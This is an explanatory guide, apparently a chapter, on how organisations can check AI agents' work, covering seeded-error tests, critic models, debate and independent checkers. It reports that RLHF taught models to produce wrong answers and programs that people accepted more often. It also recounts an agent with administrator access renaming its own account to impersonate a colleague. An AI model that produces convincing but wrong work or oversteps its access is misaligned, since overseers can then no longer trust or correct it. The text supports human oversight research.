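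The first decision is hidden because it may influence the second. One patient in ProPublica's Cigna investigation appealed after the insurer refused to pay 350 dollars for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then reviewed the records and found the test justified. This case doesn't establish why the doctors disagreed, and the outside doctor may have known the earlier decisions, but it shows how a second review inside the same organisation can repeat a mistake.

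Second reviews take a lot of time per error found if the retailer picks approvals at random. Only 6 of the 937 daily approvals are wrong, so a random 100 contain fewer than one error on average. Rechecking the kinds of refund the agent often gets wrong is more efficient. Of the 50 refunds a day with no order number and no exact match for the name, 10 are wrong. If the first reviewer stops 7 of the wrong ones and 2 correct ones, 41 approvals remain, including 3 errors. Rechecking all 41 takes about two hours at three minutes each. A random 41 approvals a day would contain about one error every four days. The retailer still needs to recheck a small random sample of the other approvals, because new kinds of failure may appear among them.

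The overlap between the two reviewers also gives a rough hit rate. If the second reviewer finds 14 wrong refunds in a mixed sample and the first had stopped 10 of them, the first reviewer's estimated hit rate is 10 out of 14, or 71%. This works only if the two miss errors independently. The estimate will be too high if both overlook the same difficult cases, and both will miss any error that leaves no trace in the case file. It is therefore best to compare the estimate with the hit rate from seeds.

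Few teams that use coding agents seem to have a second person check the agent's work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 21% of 203 developers said they relied on another developer for this.

### What each result should trigger

The retailer should decide what hit rate it needs before it sees the results. If it can accept 5 of the 20 wrong refunds it faces each day getting through, reviewers must stop at least 75%. With 40 seeds, the whole Wilson interval is above 75% only if reviewers catch 36 or more, and below 75% only if they catch 24 or fewer. Any result in between is inconclusive. For small refunds, the retailer can then keep testing with more seeds. For payments it cannot recover, it should treat an inconclusive result as a failure, because more testing would put real money at risk.

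A failed test shows that something is wrong but not what to repair. For that, the retailer needs to compare the missed cases with the decision records, which list what the reviewer checked and when:

| Pattern in the results | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss more errors late in the day or when the queue is long | Too many cases | Send fewer cases to each reviewer |
| Most reviewers miss the same kind of error and never open the evidence that reveals it | The evidence is missing or hard to reach | Improve the screen |
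| One reviewer opens the right evidence but misreads it, while others don't | Missing skill | Retrain that person and test them before they resume |
| Both rates rise and sensitivity stays the same | The reviewer has become stricter | Agree how many delays are acceptable |
| Second review finds a kind of error that nobody had seeded | An unknown failure of the agent | Add it to the system sheet, the training and the seeds |
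| Reviewers still miss too many after these repairs | People cannot do this check reliably | Withdraw the agent's permission for the action |

The order of the repairs matters. Retraining is the easiest response to announce, but it won't help if the screen hides the sender's email address or the reviewer has 20 seconds for a check that takes a minute. Retraining also implies that the reviewer is at fault, when the problem may be the job.

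The retailer should test a repair by randomly assigning refunds to the old and new arrangements during the same weeks. If it compared one month with the next instead, it could mistake a quieter season or a new version of the agent for the effect of the repair.

An organization can withdraw permission for only part of an agent's work. If reviewers reliably catch wrong amounts but not wrong customers, the agent can keep proposing refunds for customers who give an order number, while an employee handles the rest from the beginning. The agent gets the permission back when reviewers pass a test with seeded errors they have not seen before.

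## Reviewing work beyond the reviewer's own expertise

Reviewers sometimes fail a test with seeded errors because they could not have done the agent's work themselves, and more time or care won't help them. Suppose the retailer asks a coding agent to replace the program that calculates refunds. The agent delivers 6,000 lines of code, and the returns manager, who knows the refund policy well but cannot program, has to approve them. The manager could read the code for a week without recognising a mistake. A reviewer who knows no statistics has the same problem with a statistical analysis. Reviewers can also miss errors simply because the work is too long. If an agent takes 5,000 steps to merge two customer databases, reading each step for 30 seconds takes about 42 hours, and a reader can find some errors only by connecting two steps that are thousands apart.

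Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Most of them want to help people give better feedback for training AI systems, but an employer could offer reviewers the same help.

### Work that is easier to check than to produce

A reviewer can sometimes check work they could not do themselves. Say an agent draws up next month's rota for 40 shop employees. Every shift needs a key holder, nobody may work more than five days in a row, and some people cannot work on Mondays. Finding a rota that satisfies every rule might take a person days, but anyone can check a finished one rule by rule, and one broken rule is enough to reject it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, use a puzzle with the same property, 3-SAT. The solver must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, and a critic can prove an answer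 wrong by naming one condition that fails.

Suppose the agent reports that jacket returns rose because of a new supplier. To check this, a reviewer has to know which other explanations the agent should have ruled out, such as a wet spring or a change in the returns policy. These may not appear in the report, and checking the conclusion properly means redoing most of the analysis.

The refund program falls between the rota and the supplier analysis in how fully a reviewer can check it. One wrong refund is enough to prove that the program has a fault, but it could still have one after producing a hundred correct refunds.

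An organisation can sometimes make work easier to check by asking for a different result. The retailer could ask for a list of returned jackets by supplier and type of damage instead of an explanation for the returns. A warehouse employee could then check 50 entries against the jackets.

### Wrong work that convinces people

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters cannot tell correct work from work that only looks correct, the training may reward the model for either.

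Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how people judged two small models' outputs before and after such training. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs:

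| Task | Training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ratings of arguments about similar passages | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General ratings of chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy. The students put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds compared with 540 before training and writing slightly more tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards some passed all three to five of the student's tests. These programs were also harder to read, so the students depended more on testing.

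Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since found serious problems in the experiment's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model in the question task never saw the passage. For more than 85% of the questions, the model in training saw too short an extract to work out the answer. When they supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the evaluation by human judges.

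They blame the missing text for the original result, but their follow-up makes that less certain. In the original, accuracy fell as the reward rose. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not show that decline, so the change of model may explain part of the difference. They do not dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading output.

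The criticism does not change how people judged the answers, which matters more to a reviewer than the cause. People accepted about two-thirds of some wrong answers, and with similar effort they were less able to catch errors in one set of outputs than in another. The experiment is poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect, and its models are far weaker than those of 2026.

In a more recent experiment by Kaufman and Murali, programmers recognised only about half of the incorrect assertions. One incorrect assertion described a function that lists the items two lists share, each item once. The assertion wrongly kept duplicates, so for the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4 it would have rejected the correct answer, 1. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion called it wrong, though few people saw it because each programmer judged just ten assertions.

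Most of the assertions came with a plain-English comment explaining them. Even an exact comment did not make the programmers significantly more accurate. They judged 54% of assertions correctly when the comment left out a condition and 63% when there was no comment, though this difference could be due to chance. They were still more confident with the incomplete comments (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5). Programming experience did not predict who judged well.

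### Tests and formal checks

A test runs a program on an example whose right answer someone already knows. The returns manager cannot read the refund program, but can work out that a customer who bought a 189-euro jacket with a 20% voucher should get back 151.20 euros. Tests therefore let the manager check the program using their expertise in refunds.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, tests worked quite well against the untrained model but much less well against the model that had learned to pass simple tests. People tend to write few tests, and easy ones. In a pilot, the evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, while the problems came with about 34. The retailer can do better by running the new program on last month's 20,000 refunds and comparing the results with the amounts it paid. The manager then has to look only at the differences, although this won't reveal any error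 that the old and new programs share.

A formal check goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets a specification for every possible input. Software can verify the proof, so the reviewer does not have to follow it. The weak point is the specification. If it requires only that no refund exceed the price paid, a program that never issues refunds satisfies it.

If an agent also writes the specification, the reviewer has to judge a machine-written statement much like the ones that misled Kaufman and Murali's programmers. An agent that derives the specification from faulty code may copy the fault into the specification, and the proof will then succeed. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines this risk using 1,403 correct and incorrect programs written for 500 programming-contest problems.

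### Splitting the work into parts

A reviewer who cannot judge a whole analysis may be able to judge its parts, such as whether the agent counted the right jackets or used the right month. There is little direct evidence from human judges. The closest evidence comes from a follow-up in which Kaufman and Murali asked ten programmers to think aloud. Programmers did better on assertions they could compare with the function's description clause by clause. In the main experiment, the odds of a correct judgement were about twice as high for assertions containing a simple check of a data type or an arithmetic equality. Neither result comes from an experiment that gave one group the work in parts and another group the same work whole.

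Splitting work into parts for review fails when each part is sound and the error lies in how they connect. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. A reviewer who saw only the message would have seen a reasonable question addressed to Alex.

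False alarms also add up across parts. Suppose a reviewer wrongly objects to 2% of correct parts. If an analysis has 40 parts, all correct, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. An organisation that splits work therefore needs a way to settle objections without rejecting the whole analysis. It also needs someone to check that each part starts from what the previous part produced.

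### Critiques written by AI

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's work. It can help reviewers because confirming a fault usually takes less skill than finding one. Saunders and colleagues trained a model to criticise summaries of short texts. People who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. When someone had written a summary to mislead, they found the intended flaw 50% more often.

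OpenAI applied the method to code with a model called CriticGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critiques wrote more complete reviews than those working alone. They also reported more invented or trivial problems, though fewer than CriticGPT did.

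CriticGPT also examined ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless. People reviewed some of its critiques and agreed in 24% of those cases that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who worked without critiques rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

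Invented bugs are a particular danger for someone like the returns manager, who cannot tell them from real ones. The manager should ask the critic for a case that shows the fault, such as an order with two vouchers for which the program refunds 12 euros too much. If the critic is right, the manager can confirm it with a calculator.

A reviewer has less reason to trust a critic model when it reports no flaws than when it reports one. Saunders and colleagues found signs that models could recognise that an answer was flawed without being able to say what the flaw was. McAleese and colleagues tested mostly short pieces of code and did not investigate bugs spread across many lines, which long programs may well contain.

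*HalluJudge* (2026) describes invented problems as a continuing barrier to automated code review and presents a detector for comments that contain them. On projects at the software company Atlassian, about 15% of the comments the detector flagged were sound, and it missed about 15% of the invented ones (precision and recall were both 0.85).

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several praised the AI reviews for checking the code behind a paper, and one thought this was the only way in which the AI reviews were better than the human ones. These scientists could tell a good criticism from a bad one, so their praise does not show that a non-expert could do the same.

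### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each debater is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge only needs to follow the argument. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and the judges could not, but software marked each quotation that appeared in the text.

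Human judges answered 60% of questions correctly without help, 78% after questioning a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% after a debate. An agent that explains its own work is in effect a lone adviser, and in tests with AI judges, more persuasive lone advisers made the judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate.

These judges lacked only information. Any of them could have read the story, and the verified quotations gave them reliable pieces of it. The returns manager already has all 6,000 lines of code but cannot program, so a verified quotation from line 4,210 would not help.

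Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Judges got no verified quotations, and the researchers recruited them so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Among judges who had a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

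The gain is encouraging, but the final accuracy may be no better than guessing. After a debate, 53 of 92 judgements were correct, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%, and guessing would give 50%. The debate group also ended only nine points above the single-adviser group, a gap that could easily arise by chance between groups of this size.

Combining judges' verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues counted the votes of several people who had each read the debate, weighted by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing, so an organisation that tries debate should collect separate verdicts and count them. Confidence was also somewhat informative, as judgements made with confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements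 were that confident.

Reviewing work beyond one's own expertise will get harder as agents improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research from 2025 that compared oversight methods in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

### Why an agent's check of its own work proves little

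The easiest way to get a second opinion is to ask the agent whether it is sure. In the Novak case, the agent would probably look at the order it had opened, find a torn green jacket and confirm the refund. Its check would rely on the same mistaken search result as the original work.

Wang and colleagues found this pattern often in their 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The collection leaves out runs in which an agent caught its own mistake and recovered, so agents' overall record of self-checking must be better than this.

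Self-checks can still be useful. In work by Saunders and colleagues, larger models improved their summaries by criticising them. McAleese and colleagues note that self-correction has worked more clearly when the model receives outside information. The agent should therefore repeat a search or recalculate from the source records instead of rereading its own account. A person can then verify any error it reports.

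An all-clear is much less useful. In an invented example, 2% of refunds are wrong, and the agent's self-check clears 90% of the wrong ones and 99% of the correct ones. As a result, 1.8% of the refunds it clears are still wrong. The refund reviewer from the first example brings that share down to about 0.6%.

#### What makes a second checker independent

Two checkers are independent if the second is no more likely to miss an error when the first has missed it. Suppose each, working alone, would catch 14 of the retailer's 20 wrong refunds a day. If they miss errors independently, about 1.8 a day get past both (20 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they miss the same errors, the second checker catches nothing extra and 6 a day get past both.

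To make shared misses less likely, the second checker should work blind, like the second reviewer described earlier, and gather its own evidence. It should also have different weaknesses, which usually means a different method, a different model or a person. Another company's model is not enough by itself, because any model given only the summary "customer verified" will start from the same false statement.

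Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI judges suggest that discussion helps a panel more when its members differ. After panels of seven copies of one model discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be chance. In panels that mixed several models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in the mixed panels were also assigned different personalities, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference.

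A checker should also have no stake in the result. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) did not fully meet this standard in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, which tested AI code reviewers, including Claude Opus 5.5. They disclose that, for one of their questions, Claude Opus 5.5 also drafted the standard for judging the reviews, helped to classify them and settled disagreements with a second Claude model. No person checked the classifications, though the three researchers each checked a third of the code changes in the study. The results may still be right, but any blind spot of Claude Opus 5.5 could affect both its reviews and their marks.

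The retailer can measure how independent the two checkers are by giving both the same seeded errors and calculating what share of the first checker's misses the second one catches. That can be far lower than the share it catches of all the errors. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, people stopped 14% of the dangerous commands, but only 5% of those that the automated classifier had missed.

### When no aid is enough

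If the returns manager still cannot tell whether the refund program works, the retailer can limit the program, for example to refunds below 50 euros with a daily ceiling on the total. These limits cap the loss at a sum the retailer has chosen in advance, though they do not make the program more correct.

The retailer can also introduce the program in reversible steps. For the first month, the old program pays the refunds while the new one only calculates them. The retailer then switches over one type of refund at a time, keeps the old program ready and holds each payment for a day. It must continue comparing the amounts daily during the changeover to catch errors in time. It must also keep a record of everything the agent changed outside the program, because going back to the old program will not undo those changes.

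A third option is to hire an outside programmer, who could concentrate on the part of the 6,000 lines that calculates and pays refunds. Since experience did not predict accuracy among Kaufman and Murali's programmers, the retailer should test the specialist too, by planting a few known faults in a copy of the code. It should also involve the specialist before the agent starts, because a specialist can require short, separate modules that are easier to check, whereas the manager can only accept or refuse the finished code.

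The retailer should not use the agent at all for some work. Suppose it plans to end a supplier's contract because of an analysis that nobody available can check, and hiring a specialist would cost more than the analysis is worth. The retailer should then decide on other grounds. It could still treat the agent's conclusion as a lead and have the warehouse inspect 100 of that supplier's jackets before they go on sale.
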